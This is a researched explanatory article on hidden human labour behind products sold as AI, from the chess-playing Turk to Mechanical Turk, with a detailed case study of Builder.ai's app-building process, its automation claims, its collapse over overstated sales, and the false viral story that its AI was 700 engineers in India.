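# Hidden human labour behind AI products: the Builder.ai case and AI layoffs that become outsourcing

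## Where people work inside products sold as AI

Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom-made apps, depended on hundreds of human programmers to build them. It also had a working AI system, according to former staff who spoke to the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer for *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*. In June 2025 news outlets around the world falsely reported that the company's AI assistant was really about 700 engineers in India. One of these reports was *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees*, in International Business Times.

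Many products sold as AI need people to function. Their work is hidden human labour when the seller does not make it plain to customers or investors. Someone who believes that only software reads a message may write things in it that they would not tell a stranger. An investor who believes that software does the work expects costs to stay low as sales grow, but costs will rise if every new customer takes up another hour of somebody's time. The rumour about Builder.ai mixed up two different arrangements: people posing as a chatbot, and people writing code after the chatbot had taken the order.

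### Five places where people work

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) sorts this work into preparation, impersonation and verification. It draws on interviews and 908 questionnaires from a study of technology companies and online task workers in France in 2017 and 2018. Exception handling and remote steering should be separate categories, because in both a person steps in while a machine is already running.

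People do the preparation work before a product reaches anyone. An image-search program learns to recognise a camelback couch (one with a curved back) from a few hundred pictures that somebody has already labelled. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes one such labeller, a father named Justin who fitted the tasks around his sons' naps and had to look up what a camelback couch was. In France, workers recorded themselves asking a virtual assistant about the weather in several ways, and one worker circled tomatoes in photographs of salads without knowing why. Around 2020, a simple category label cost the buyer one or two cents, and a pixel-by-pixel tracing of an image cost a few dollars. Few customers hear of this work, but it does not by itself make the word "automatic" false, because the finished system may run without human help.

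Impersonation means a person does the task while the seller leads the user to believe a machine is doing it. For example, the founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up whose e-mail assistant arranges meetings, answered every request by hand for eight months because nobody had yet written the algorithm. They then had data scientists turn the recurring patterns into code.

In exception handling, people take over only the cases that an automated system cannot settle. From 2016, Uber asked drivers for selfies, which software compared with the photo on file. Gray and Suri illustrate this check with an invented but typical case. A driver shaves off his beard, the pictures no longer match, and his account is frozen. A woman at her kitchen table in Hyderabad compares the two faces with a timer running and clicks "okay". The driver can then collect his passenger, who is unaware of the check. By their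 count, such exchanges decided one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, roughly 13,000 a day.

People also check finished output. J., one of the French interviewees, spent six months listening to recordings, usually three to fifteen seconds long, of people talking to a virtual assistant and correcting errors in the automatic transcripts. The assistant was already on the market, and its users did not know about her.

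People can also check answers before they go out. Once Julie Desk had its algorithm, its founders reported that the machine handled 80% of the work correctly and people corrected the other 20%. But an operator approved every reply before it was sent. The human share, the fraction of tasks in which a person takes part before the result is final, was therefore 100%, and the automation rate, which is one minus the human share, was zero. A service like this could still advertise itself as "80% automated" by citing the share of work the machine handled correctly.

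Lastly, people steer machines remotely. A young video-game enthusiast may be driving the robot that delivers a salad, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*. This direct control is called teleoperation. In remote assistance, the person only advises a vehicle or robot that controls its own movement. Pendergrast's *Performing Automation* compares the remote helpers of "self-driving" cars to actors whose audience is somewhere else.

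Real products use people in more than one of these places. As of May 2019, people placed up to a quarter of the calls of Google Duplex, a telephone assistant that books restaurant tables. Tubaro and colleagues class this as impersonation. These callers were also handling exceptions and helping to train the assistant.

### What the seller claimed, and to whom

A seller can disclose human work openly, disclose it in small print, or conceal it. Builder.ai's marketing varied in how clearly it disclosed this work. One brochure did so in its title, *Builder.ai combines talented humans with innovative AI to build apps*. The web page *Natasha Everywhere*, written in the voice of the company's AI assistant, advertised an "AI powered" platform that spared customers the trouble of managing developers. A little further on, it mentioned "handing over to a verified network of human developers" for finishing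 touches and customisation. Readers who stopped at "AI powered" would not learn that people wrote some of the code, and even those who read the whole passage would not learn how much. A disclosure deep in the terms of service or a privacy policy is even easier to miss.

A luxury travel start-up where one of Tubaro and colleagues' interviewees had been an intern concealed its use of human labour. Its publicity stressed automation and described a recommender system that drew on customers' social media, but the company used no machine learning, and workers in Madagascar did everything. The intern, a student who had hoped to learn technical skills, was upset. Another case is a 2024 video that purported to show a program, trained on the late comedian George Carlin's work, performing new material. After Carlin's estate threatened to sue, a spokesperson for one of the people who made the video conceded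 that a person had written the jokes.

Human involvement is often good design. The data company Figure Eight sold a method in which computers filled in the dataset rows they could complete with high confidence, and people did the rest. If a false alarm can cost an Uber driver a day's income, a human check is better than an unreviewed suspension.

The technology site The Information reported that more than 1,000 workers in India trained Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for shops without checkouts, and reviewed some of its sales. An anonymous source said the system needed up to 700 reviews for every 1,000 transactions. Amazon disputed this account and told Scientific American that "far fewer" people did the work, but would not give numbers. Amazon vice president Dilip Kumar defended the practice, writing that human reviewers are common in any AI system where accuracy is a high priority.

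Kumar is right about the practice, and shoppers who wanted to leave without queuing could do so whether a person or software added up the bill. His defence is less relevant to a shop owner who buys the system or an investor who values it, because the number of reviews per sale affects what it costs to run. The true human share remains unknown, since one side relies on a single unnamed source and the other has given no figure. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what a customer buys or an investor pays, so the same claim can be material to one audience and hardly matter to another.

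Start-ups have reasons to use human workers in products sold as AI. Machine learning requires expensive hardware, scarce specialists and good data, and Tubaro and colleagues suggest that a company under pressure may find it cheaper to split the job into small tasks for low-paid workers. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some companies seem to regard these workers as an interim step until the automation improves. It is hard to say how often this becomes deceit. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI that matched their offer in about 60% of them. Newspapers reported that the other 40% did no AI, but even if that were so, many of them may have been running ordinary software with no hidden workers.

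### From the chess-playing Turk to Mechanical Turk

The trick is much older than computers. In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Turk, a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes that appeared to play strong chess. He opened the machine to show spectators the clockwork, but a human player sat hidden beneath the chessboard and worked the figure by candlelight. Successive owners exhibited the Turk until a fire destroyed it in 1854. Many people suspected a hidden player, but nobody proved it in public until after the fire, when an owner's son published articles revealing the secret.

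Researchers who design computer interfaces later found an honest use for the same set-up. In the "Wizard of Oz" method, named after the man behind the curtain in the story, a participant types or talks to what looks like a working program while a hidden experimenter supplies the answers. The psychologist John F. Kelley named the method around 1980, while developing a calendar program that accepted ordinary English. Designers use it to learn how people would address a machine before anyone has built it. The researchers deceive participants for an hour or so, then tell them the truth. Julie Desk's founders learned about their users in much the same way, but with real meetings.

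Amazon borrowed the chess machine's name in 2005 for Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses paid people for small online tasks. Its tagline was "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Amazon first used the service internally to remove duplicates from its catalogue. Outside customers could then write programs that sent questions to people and paid for the answers, much as programs call one another through an application programming interface (API). The site's page for new customers advertised "Human intelligence through an API". Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it once had more than 500,000 registered workers.

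Amazon was therefore open with the businesses that bought the labour. But a business could build the answers into its own app without telling the app's users that people had produced them.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. The company gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), though AI systems had by then taken over some of the simple tasks. Tubaro and colleagues argue that such human work is a permanent part of making AI, because new systems always need new data and their output always needs checking. Gray and Suri describe "the paradox of automation's last mile", in which each technical advance leaves new tasks for people. The closure is evidence against the idea that any particular task will always need people. It is weaker evidence against the general claim that AI will keep needing human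 work, since analysts attribute the closure to workers leaving for rival data companies such as Scale AI and Mercor.

### Ghost work, fauxtomation and AI washing

Gray and Suri's term "ghost work" is about employment. It covers the human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems that outsiders find hard to see, often because someone has hidden it on purpose. In a talk covered in Harvard Law School's *The hidden labor supporting algorithms*, Gray said this work is often sold as "the magic button of the Internet". Gray and Suri call on-demand work neither good nor bad in itself. They worry about people like the photo checker in Hyderabad, who may go unpaid if her answer fails a review and has no real way to complain. She would face that problem even if Uber had never claimed that software made the decision.

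The word "fauxtomation", proposed by the writer Astra Taylor, draws attention to exaggerated claims about automation and whom they serve. Her main example in *The Automation Charade* (2018), McDonald's ordering kiosks, involves no hidden worker. Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of the chain, had presented the kiosks as machines that replaced staff because of the campaign for a $15 minimum wage. In the company's promotional video, Taylor saw customers entering their own orders, unpaid, while employees brought meals to the tables. She argues that talk of automation teaches workers that they are disposable. The essay is openly a polemic, and one promotional video cannot show how the kiosks affected staffing, but her observation that a task can pass to someone else without disappearing is useful. Taylor also applies the word to the work of moderators who screen social media posts while users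 credit an algorithm. Scientific American uses it in this narrower sense, for human work presented as technology.

AI washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, originally meant overstating the part AI plays in a product. By 2026 journalists also used it for employers who overstate the part AI plays in a decision, above all in an AI-attributed layoff, meaning a job cut that the employer explains by AI, whether or not AI does the work afterwards. Neither sense requires a hidden worker. For example, Taylor mocks a "smart oven" that scans a barcode to find the reheating instructions for a ready meal. She thinks the advertising oversold the oven, even though no hidden person operates it.

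Casilli (2024), in *How robot drive-thrus scare and exploit fast food workers*, argues that today's AI leads to workers being replaced by lower-paid workers, not by robots. Testing that in a given case means finding out who does the work next, and where. Outsourcing is giving work to another company, in any country, and offshoring is moving work to another country, inside or outside the same company. A bank in Leeds outsources without offshoring if it hires a call-centre firm across the street, and does the reverse if it opens its own call centre in Manila. Builder.ai did both. It used 500 to 1,000 external developers, supplied by outsourcing companies, who worked in countries including India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine and Poland.

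## How Builder.ai built its customers' apps

In July 2025, the news site Rest of World reported that a customer had paid Builder.ai about $7,000 for a dating app and received buggy prototypes. Orders like this passed between software and people several times before the customer saw a result. Builder.ai described most of the stages in its advertising and its rules for outsourced coders, and former staff have since supplied some of the missing details. The process changed over the years, but between 2021 and 2024 it worked roughly as follows.

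### From the chat to the price

The customer began on the company's website by chatting with Natasha, its AI assistant. The software matched the customer's description to a stock of known features. For a dating app these might include a sign-up page, profiles with photographs and private messages. By October 2024, according to the company's *Latest updates* (2024), Natasha could pick out features while the customer was still describing the idea and add them straight to the order. Earlier customers had clicked through menus. In 2019 they started by choosing a well-known app that resembled their idea, such as Uber or Facebook, according to Inc42's *AI-Driven Or Sham?*

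Staff also talked to customers. In its launch announcement, *Builder.ai introduces Natasha, the world's first AI software expert* (2021), the company said the software would also listen in on these conversations, tag the features that came up and send employees questions to ask. Customers would therefore deal with a person prompted by software they couldn't see, which is nearly the opposite of a person posing as software. On an undated web page, *Putting the AI into Builder*, the company claimed to gather 80% of the information at this stage automatically, but did not explain how it calculated that figure.

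Each standard feature came with a block of reusable code. A programmer who has written a log-in screen for a taxi app can reuse it in a dating app, and Builder.ai hoped to collect such blocks from thousands of projects. It later advertised more than 650 of them. In an August 2019 blog post called *A little bit about AI and more straight from the builders mouth*, the company, which still traded as Engineer.ai, reported 2,055 uses of features across its last 130 projects, or about 16 per project.

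Software used the chosen features to work out the tasks, a price and a timetable, and put them on a "Buildcard". Digitalisation World described an early version that guaranteed a maximum price and gave an estimated delivery date. The company said in 2019 that no person took part in the calculation. Several employees told the Wall Street Journal that conventional software did the calculation, without AI. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder and chief executive, replied that a formula did produce the price, but that small neural networks updated the formula's inputs, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Should Engineer.Ai Be Blamed For Exaggerated Claims?*

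A customer ordering a dating app would have received an automatic quote either way. The difference mattered more to investors, who may have thought they were paying for rare expertise.

### The people who did the building

Once a project was under way, a human team worked on it. Builder.ai listed the team's unusual job titles in the *Capacity Network Partner Policies*, its undated rules for the outsourcing firms that supplied its coders. A "productologist" was a product manager who defined what the app should do and how it should feel to use. People did this job even though Builder.ai advertised Natasha as the world's first AI product manager. A "sensei" designed the technical solution, and a "ninja" managed the project and was responsible for its delivery.

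A designer drew the app's screens. Software then turned the drawings into front-end code, which creates the part of an app that users see and touch. The company said this conversion took 60 seconds. According to Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, designers used an in-house tool called Builder Whiteboard to import their work from the design program Figma. They could also make clickable prototypes in the tool, which later exported code directly into the customer's project.

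Programmers from the outsourcing firms, which Builder.ai called "capacity partners", customised this code and wrote what the library lacked, such as any unusual matching rule the dating-app customer might want. Each programmer first took an online test that set their skill level. Software then assigned them to projects, and the company said no humans were involved in this step. Its spokesperson said in 2019 that the software used a decision tree, a model that reaches a result through a series of choices. Employees objected that this was not AI.

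Builder.ai's partner rules required these coders to do all their work inside Builder IDE, the company's own programming environment, and to pass a facial-recognition check to log in. A program called Builder Tracker recorded their hours against each task. If Builder IDE sat idle for more than five minutes, the company would switch the tracker off remotely. Every month it compared the recorded hours with the project team's view of the work. It did not pay for unrecorded hours, and it could make the outsourcing firm correct defects at the firm's expense. Work had to stop while Builder.ai's tools were down.

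The monitoring was a response to false billing. Orosz reports that the system flagged contractors who billed for eight hours but had been active for fewer. Yash Mittal, a former associate product director, wrote that the company had not expected so much fraud and spent nearly two years in a "cat and mouse" game before bringing it under control. Activity in a programming environment is an imperfect measure of work, because programmers also read, think and attend meetings. But a few programmers doing so would not explain a problem that took the company that long to control.

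The billing trouble also suggests that software did not do most of the work of building the apps. Builder.ai quoted customers a price in advance and paid its partners by the hour, so extra hours could reduce its margin. Padded timesheets would have been a much smaller threat if its software had done most of the building. Mittal called the external developers the main bottleneck in expanding the business.

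### The code generator of 2023 and 2024

In December 2023 Builder.ai announced that Natasha would also write new code from a customer's description. The company demonstrated the tool in April 2024 and explained the method in *Turning your voice into code*. Suppose the dating-app customer wanted people to be able to hide their profiles for a week. Natasha recorded the request as a "feature note". It then searched for related material in the company's Knowledge Graph, a store of information about past features and conversations. A large language model used that material to write "user stories", short descriptions of what a user should be able to do, each with a checklist for deciding whether the feature worked.

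A component called Story Analyser checked the stories and divided them into programming tasks. The generator wrote the code on a separate copy of the project and inserted it into one of the reusable blocks without changing the block's existing certified code. It also wrote tests, which covered both intended use and cases such as a blank e-mail field. According to Orosz, the generator wrote the tests before the code, and the system proposed adding the code to the project only if it passed them.

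Builder.ai built its own software around other companies' language models, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Many genuine AI products work this way. Builder.ai's engineers tested each new model on their own set of coding problems and picked the one that did best. Engineers who worked on the system told Orosz that it felt about as capable as Devin and Factory, two other AI programming tools.

The tool was still limited in 2024. It took a few minutes to produce code, but the demonstration video cut out the wait. The company invited the public to join a waiting list to try it. In its April announcement, *Builder.ai Automates Path from User Story Direct to Working Code* (2024), the company aimed for machines to complete over 90% of the code "by the full rollout", counting reused blocks as well as newly generated code. Language models have since become far better at programming, so these limits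 don't show what a similar system could do today.

Builder.ai had been selling apps since 2018 and entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025. The generator did not exist for most of that time, so Natasha did not write earlier customers' custom features this way.

### Checking and delivery

Finished code went through several automatic checks, whether a person or the generator had written it. Software tested the app's functions, and Natasha tried to repair any errors. Other programs scanned for security problems and compared the screens with the designs the customer had approved. An internal tool, SenseiBot, could review and merge changes and install new versions of an app.

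*Putting the AI into Builder.ai*, the company's brochure, describes a 60-second comparison of an app's screens across devices. The company boasted that testing had once taken two to three weeks and now took 60 seconds, but comparing screens is a small part of testing. A dating app, for example, can look exactly like its design and still send a message to the wrong person. After the screen comparison, people from the expert network reviewed the whole app.

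After this review the customer received the app and its source code, and owned both. The company said it used software to predict delays and move staff to projects that were falling behind.

### What the company claimed, from 2018 to 2021

Builder.ai mentioned its human workers from early on. In *Engineer.ai raises $29.5 Million Series A so Everyone can Build Bespoke Software* (2018), which announced its first large investment, the company called itself "human-assisted AI" and said "elastic human capacity from around the world" customised its building blocks. On *Builder*, an undated product page, the company has Natasha promise that "me and my network of geeks" will build the customer's app. Orosz dates this line to 2021, but the page uses the company's old name, Engineer.ai, so the line is probably older.

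Duggal went much further at an event in New Delhi in 2018. He said that AI did most of the work and that more than 26,000 engineers added "little pieces that are missing", according to The Next Web's *This startup's 'AI' to build your apps is just a bunch of human devs* (2019). He gave the event's app as an example, saying that AI had done 82% of the work in under an hour and that human engineers had needed five weeks for the rest. Inc42 reports the claim differently, as 82% of the apps the company made in 2017.

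In the event-app version, the remaining 18% took at least 200 times as long as the part that AI supposedly did, since one engineer working 40 hours a week for five weeks puts in 200 hours. The 82% may have been a share of features or lines of code, but it cannot have been a share of working time, which accounts for most of the cost of a custom app.

Robert Holdheim, an American executive hired in late 2018 to run the business, sued the company in Los Angeles in February 2019. He said it had fired him unjustly for pointing out problems, and he called the company "smoke and mirrors". According to The Next Web, Holdheim had confronted Duggal about misuse of funds, and Duggal replied that every start-up "exaggerates to get funding". Holdheim's lawsuit gives only his side, and he had an obvious grievance, but six months later at least one other insider was making similar complaints.

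On 14 August 2019 the Wall Street Journal published *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy*, by Newley Purnell and Parmy Olson. The reporters had seen company documents and spoken to several people who knew the company's operations, including current and former staff. According to the extract on Slashdot, these sources indicated that engineers in India and elsewhere assembled most of the code, and that AI assembled none of it. People familiar with the company also told the Journal that it had begun developing its AI only two months earlier and was at least a year from using it in its main services.

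Some of the company's later publicity fits that timing. In its 2021 announcement, Builder.ai wrote that much of the AI behind Natasha came from "the last two years", meaning since about September 2019. This casts some doubt on the 2018 claim that AI already did most of the building, but does not disprove it, since the company could have replaced older systems.

The Journal's sources also doubted that the company had the data to build such AI. Crnkovic-Friis, an outsider consulted by the reporters, said many start-ups would need to collect thousands of customer requests, with help from human engineers, before they could develop this sort of technology. Employees said the company had not collected the data it needed. In its blog post, the company listed more than 22,000 user stories and 18,000 bugs that it had matched to features. Such records are useful raw material, but having them is far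 from having trained a system that can program.

The company said in its defence that it had never promised full automation. "We don't claim to fully automate App Development," it wrote in the blog post, and it called fully automatic programming "many years away". Duggal told Analytics India Magazine that it was at least seven years off. He also denied telling investors that 80% of the platform was complete. Two investors, Jungle Ventures and SoftBank's Deepcore fund, publicly supported him, and Jungle said the company had always been honest about its "human-assisted AI".

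This defence is partly right. "Human-assisted" appears in the 2018 funding announcement, nine months before the Journal's report, so the company did not invent the phrase when it got into trouble. But the phrase suggests that people only helped a machine do the main job, while the staff accounts describe people doing that job with some help from software. Denying full automation also does not address the complaint that the company had exaggerated partial automation.

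The blog post also gave a lower figure than Duggal had given on stage, attributing about 60% of an app to the machine and 40% to people. The company based the 60% on its estimate of how much of a product is duplicated code in traditional software development. It was therefore crediting its machine with the repetition found in ordinary software. Any competent software firm reuses code. A program that finds the right block and puts it in place can save time, but programmers had to write the block first.

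The company made more specific claims in September 2021, when it launched the beta of Natasha's customer chat. It had used the name Natasha since at least 2018. It promised that turning an idea into a specification, which took a conventional software firm two to six weeks, could now take an hour. This is plausible for an app made of standard features, since the software only had to recommend items from a list and add up their cost. Duggal also invited readers to imagine phoning Natasha and having an app in Apple's store three days later, but he described this as the future. The announcement said experts would "finish off the last mile", which understated work that had taken five weeks in Duggal's own example.

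### How much of the work was AI?

Orosz's interviews with former engineers give the best available figures for the workforce. The groups may overlap.

| Group | Approximate size | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Code generator team | 15, mostly in Britain, with about 3 in India | Natasha's code generator |
| AI team at its peak | 30 | The company's AI products and services |
| Internal engineers | 300 | In-house tools, including substitutes for Zoom, Slack and Jira |
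| Outsourced developers | 500 to 1,000, in several countries | Customers' apps |

The company had once spoken of a much larger workforce. In 2018 Business Insider reported that its network had more than 30,000 engineers, and Entrepreneur reported 32,000, including 10,000 in India. These were probably people the company could call on through its partners, since the 2019 blog post mentions access to 132 software firms. Entrepreneur also reported a plan to have 250,000 engineers in India within two years. The company was fairly open about its programmers when it gave the press these numbers. It is hard to see why it would want 25 times as many in India if they only added little pieces.

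The Builder.ai engineers who spoke to Orosz say that the AI was real, and so does Manpreet Ratia, who replaced Duggal as chief executive in early 2025. A dozen former employees told Rest of World that people did the vast majority of the work. Both accounts can be true, because fifteen engineers can build a working code generator while hundreds of others write most of the code for customers. Orosz's sources recalled an internal conflict over whether the company's main product was Natasha or its custom development service.

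None of these witnesses is neutral. The engineers know their system worked because they built it, but they feared that the rumour about 700 people posing as AI would damage their careers. Ratia came from Jungle Ventures, as BusinessCloud notes, and Jungle had helped lead the 2018 investment round. The dozen who spoke to Rest of World are a small part of a large workforce. But their account fits the other numbers. Builder.ai was working on more than 500 customer apps in 2024, which comes to between one and two outsourced developers per app.

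No one has published figures for how many hours of work or lines of code came from people and how many from software. The company said that people reviewed all code before delivery, so every app involved human work, just as all of Julie Desk's e-mails did. That would be true however much of the code Natasha had written, so counting by app does not show how the work was divided.

Orosz has a good argument against the separate rumour that programmers secretly posed as a code generator. Each answer would have taken a programmer perhaps 10 to 30 minutes, and customers would have noticed the wait. An employer could have demanded answers within three minutes, but by 2024 the programmer would have used a language model to meet the deadline. It would have been cheaper to connect the customer to the model directly, as Builder.ai did. The argument is weaker for 2021, before such models were widely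 available, but Natasha's chat then mainly had to suggest features and prices, which ordinary software could do.

Duggal's lawyer defended the company more broadly in 2025, telling BusinessCloud that it had a "publicly known hybrid architecture" in which engineers worked alongside automated tools. The public could have known that people were involved, but the company's figures were a poor guide to how much of the work people did. Its website claimed that "60% of the code is automated", which would lead most readers to think that AI wrote more than half of each app. If the figure rested on the same reasoning as in 2019, it mostly meant that the company reused old code.

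Builder.ai's brochure also advertised an "Almost 0% failure rate", against 78% for the industry, but did not define failure, so the claim cannot be checked. One customer's buggy dating app does not disprove a rate, but a customer who pays $7,000 and gets prototypes that do not work properly would call that a failure, and the brochure does not show whether the company counted it as one.

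## How Builder.ai failed and how the 700-engineer story spread

Builder.ai collapsed in May 2025 after its lenders discovered its sales were about a quarter of what it had forecast. At the end of that month, a post on X claimed the company's AI was really 700 Indian programmers. News outlets merged the two stories, and many readers concluded that Builder.ai went bankrupt because somebody had exposed its fake AI.

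### The loan and the missing sales

In May 2023, the Qatar Investment Authority and other investors put $250 million into Builder.ai, at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. The following year the company needed an emergency loan. It told a group of lenders, led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit, to expect sales of $220 million for 2024, according to Sun's *Startup Builder.ai overestimated sales by 300% to key creditors*. The company secured $50 million in October.

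Duggal asked for more money in December. The board checked the figures again and found that sales for the year were heading for about $100 million. By February the directors had pushed him out as chief executive, although he stayed on the board and kept the title of "chief wizard". They authorised another $75 million for the company and had an independent auditor check its accounts. The auditor put 2024 sales at about $50 million.

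The Financial Times reported slightly different revenue figures, taken from provisional accounts. According to DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*, the accounts showed about $55 million for 2024 and about $45 million for 2023, for which the company had previously reported $180 million. Some articles call the 2024 gap a 300% overestimate and others a 75% cut. Both are right, because the $165 million difference is 300% of $55 million and 75% of $220 million.

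The 2023 figure is harder to excuse, because a company ought to know what it sold last year, whereas a forecast can go wrong if a big customer backs out. Builder.ai first lowered the figure to $140 million, and Ratia blamed Middle Eastern resellers that had sold less than expected, according to Tech.eu's *AI unicorn Builder.ai confirms insolvency proceedings* (2025). The figure then fell by another $95 million in the provisional accounts. Some of the recorded sales had gone unpaid for very long periods. The new management hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm reportedly indicated that someone may have tried to inflate revenue.

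Former employees had told Bloomberg in March that the company had several times reported sales more than 20% above its actual bookings. Ratia suggested that discounts to customers might explain the discrepancies. Discounts could plausibly explain a 20% gap, but not the loss of 75% of a year's sales.

The lenders declared the company in default and took most of its cash. Ratia said on 20 May that Viola had seized $37 million and left $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Other accounts differ. IBTimes UK's *Builder.ai Collapses* dates the loan to 2023, and Laffaz's *India’s ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* (2026) puts the seizure at $50 million, which was the size of the loan. Ratia's figures are the best available, since he was running the company and gave them on the day it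 announced its insolvency.

Indian rules prevented Ratia from using the remaining $5 million. He tried to pay wages from an account in Singapore, but the creditors seized that money too, according to The Deep Dive's *The Fall of Builder.ai*.

In a memo to investors, Ratia blamed the lenders for cutting off access to the loan. He said the company's recovery was on track and that revenue for the quarter had already beaten expectations. But Builder.ai also owed $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft, one of its investors. Those two debts came to about twice its 2024 sales, so the company would have been in serious trouble even with the $37 million back in its accounts. Some of the debt may have been for computing that it resold, since cloud hosting was one of its products.

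Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #137*, suggests that building in-house tools the company could have bought also contributed to the weak sales.

The company had already cut about 270 of its 770 staff in April. On 2 June it filed in Delaware for chapter 7 bankruptcy, the American procedure for closing a company and selling its assets. It did not start formal proceedings in Britain at the same time, so about 200 former employees there lacked the case number that the Insolvency Service required for them to claim redundancy pay from the government. On 17 July a creditor, Unity Marketing, asked the High Court in London to wind up the British company, and The Gazette's *Petitions to Wind Up (Companies)* (2025) listed a hearing for 10 September.

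### The round-tripping allegation

Suppose an app maker bills a news site $1 million for an app, the news site bills the app maker $1 million for advertising, and both pay. Each can now report an extra $1 million in sales, but its costs have risen by the same amount, so it has no more money or profit than before. Investors may still pay more for a share of either company, because they often value young companies by their sales.

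Round-tripping is when two companies inflate their sales by passing money back and forth, invoicing each other for little or no real work. Two companies can also buy from each other legitimately.

On 31 May 2025 Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai had done this with VerSe Innovation, the Bengaluru company that owns the news app Dailyhunt. The article, *Builder.ai faked business with Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales, sources say*, by Sun, Bergen and Purnell, was based on company documents and unnamed people with direct knowledge of the practice. Newley Purnell had also co-written the Wall Street Journal's 2019 article about Builder.ai's AI.

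According to these sources, Builder.ai collected nearly $60 million from VerSe between 2021 and 2024 for services such as app development. It paid VerSe and a VerSe subsidiary about the same amount for services such as marketing. The companies appeared to vary the dates and sizes of the invoices to avoid suspicion. The sources said that in many cases neither company had delivered anything for the money.

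VerSe denies all of this. Its co-founder, Umang Bedi, called the claim that it had billed or paid for services that did not exist "absolutely baseless and false". The company told Manchanada (*VerSe denies revenue manipulation charges, calls claims baseless and defamatory*) that over five years it had bought $80 million of services from Builder.ai and sold it $53 million of advertising, so the sums did not match. Bedi also shared cloud usage records, support tickets, evidence of more than 26 software releases and advertising campaign statistics.

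The $27 million difference is evidence against a scheme in which every payment was returned, although up to $53 million could still have been paid and then returned. Bedi's records suggest that Builder.ai did supply software and computing. But the allegation was only that services were missing in many cases, and usage records cannot show whether VerSe paid a normal price.

VerSe also points to its auditor, Deloitte, which approved its accounts for the year to March 2024 as "true and fair". In the same report, Deloitte warned that VerSe lacked proper controls over its advertising revenue and its dealings with suppliers, among other things. Bedi described these as common process problems and said Deloitte had found no material misstatement.

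Even if the whole allegation is true, it accounts for only part of the missing revenue. Builder.ai cut its 2023 sales figure by $135 million, more than twice what it reportedly collected from VerSe over four years.

### How a post became a headline

Many outlets quoted a post by Bernhard Engelbrecht, the founder of Ebern Finance. WizCase's *Microsoft-Backed “AI” Was Actually 700 Indian Workers* reproduces its opening: "The Natasha neural network turned out to be 700 Indian programmers". Engelbrecht wrote that customers' requests went to an office in India, where the programmers, not AI, wrote the code. The post had 2.8 million views within 24 hours, according to MobyGeek's *Builder.ai Collapse Exposes Massive AI Fraud in Tech Industry*.

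Linas Beliūnas, who writes a finance newsletter, then shared the claim with his more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn. He wrote that the company "had no AI" and was "just a group of Indian developers pretending to write code as AI". Outlets including Mashable, MSN and India's Business Standard ran headlines about human workers behind the AI. The Financial Times later traced the claim to a post on X. Orosz describes the person who posted it as a self-proclaimed crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting.

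The claim also changed as it spread. Engelbrecht had exaggerated how much of the programming was done by people, but hundreds of outsourced programmers did write much of the code in customers' apps. On 6 June, Mousicos (2025) wrote in *AI Chatbot Turns Out to Be 700 Engineers in India* that the engineers had also posed as the chatbot.

TechSpot published the most detailed version of the story, which it attributed to Bloomberg. In this version, engineers in Noida and Bangalore were instructed to mimic AI-generated responses. A former engineer said that staff were told never to mention their location or use Indian English phrases, and that the team timed its updates to British business hours. Bloomberg's articles on the sales forecast and on VerSe contain none of this. If the engineer's account is accurate, it better fits an attempt to make customers think the programmers were in Britain than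 an attempt to pass them off as AI, since a chatbot would have no reason to keep business hours.

The viral claim spread too late to have caused the collapse. By the time Engelbrecht's post spread, the lenders had taken the cash and Builder.ai had announced its insolvency. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed AI Firm Hires Auditors After Overstating Sales* (2025) had reported the trouble with the accounts two months earlier, on 31 March. But on 3 June, The Express Tribune's *Microsoft-backed Builder.ai bankrupt after ‘AI’ powered by 700 Indian engineers* (2025) said that the company had filed for bankruptcy after the revelation about its workforce. It also said that Microsoft alone had invested $455 million, which is roughly the total from all investors.

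The broader accusation, that Builder.ai exaggerated its AI, was nearly six years old by then. The Wall Street Journal had reported it in August 2019, and investors still put $250 million into the company in 2023.

### Was there anything in it?

Orosz tested the claim by trying to design the fraud himself. With one programmer per customer, 700 programmers could serve at most 700 customers at a time, and the long wait for each reply would have revealed that people were writing the code. Showing customers the code as the programmer typed it would have looked less suspicious but taken just as long. By 2024, a language model would have been faster and cheaper than the programmers.

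This shows that the scheme would have been pointless in 2024, but Builder.ai could still have tried it. What engineers told Orosz about the code generator is better evidence, because they had worked on it. Builder.ai also mentioned its "exceptionally talented human developers" in *Putting the AI into Builder.ai*, which seems unlikely if it was trying to pass them off as software.

Nobody has established where the number 700 came from. The Pragmatic Engineer suggests it is a garbled reference to the 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers, which is a reasonable guess. The company's own staff of about 770 is another possible source. Both groups worked in several countries, so neither was a team of 700 in India.

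### The correction and the people it did not reach

Orosz had repeated the claim in his newsletter. After talking to former Builder.ai engineers, he retracted it on 12 June 2025 and wrote that he had not yet seen another publication do the same. The next day, eWeek stated in the headline of *700 Engineers* (Abdullahi, 2025) that engineers, not AI, had developed the company's code.

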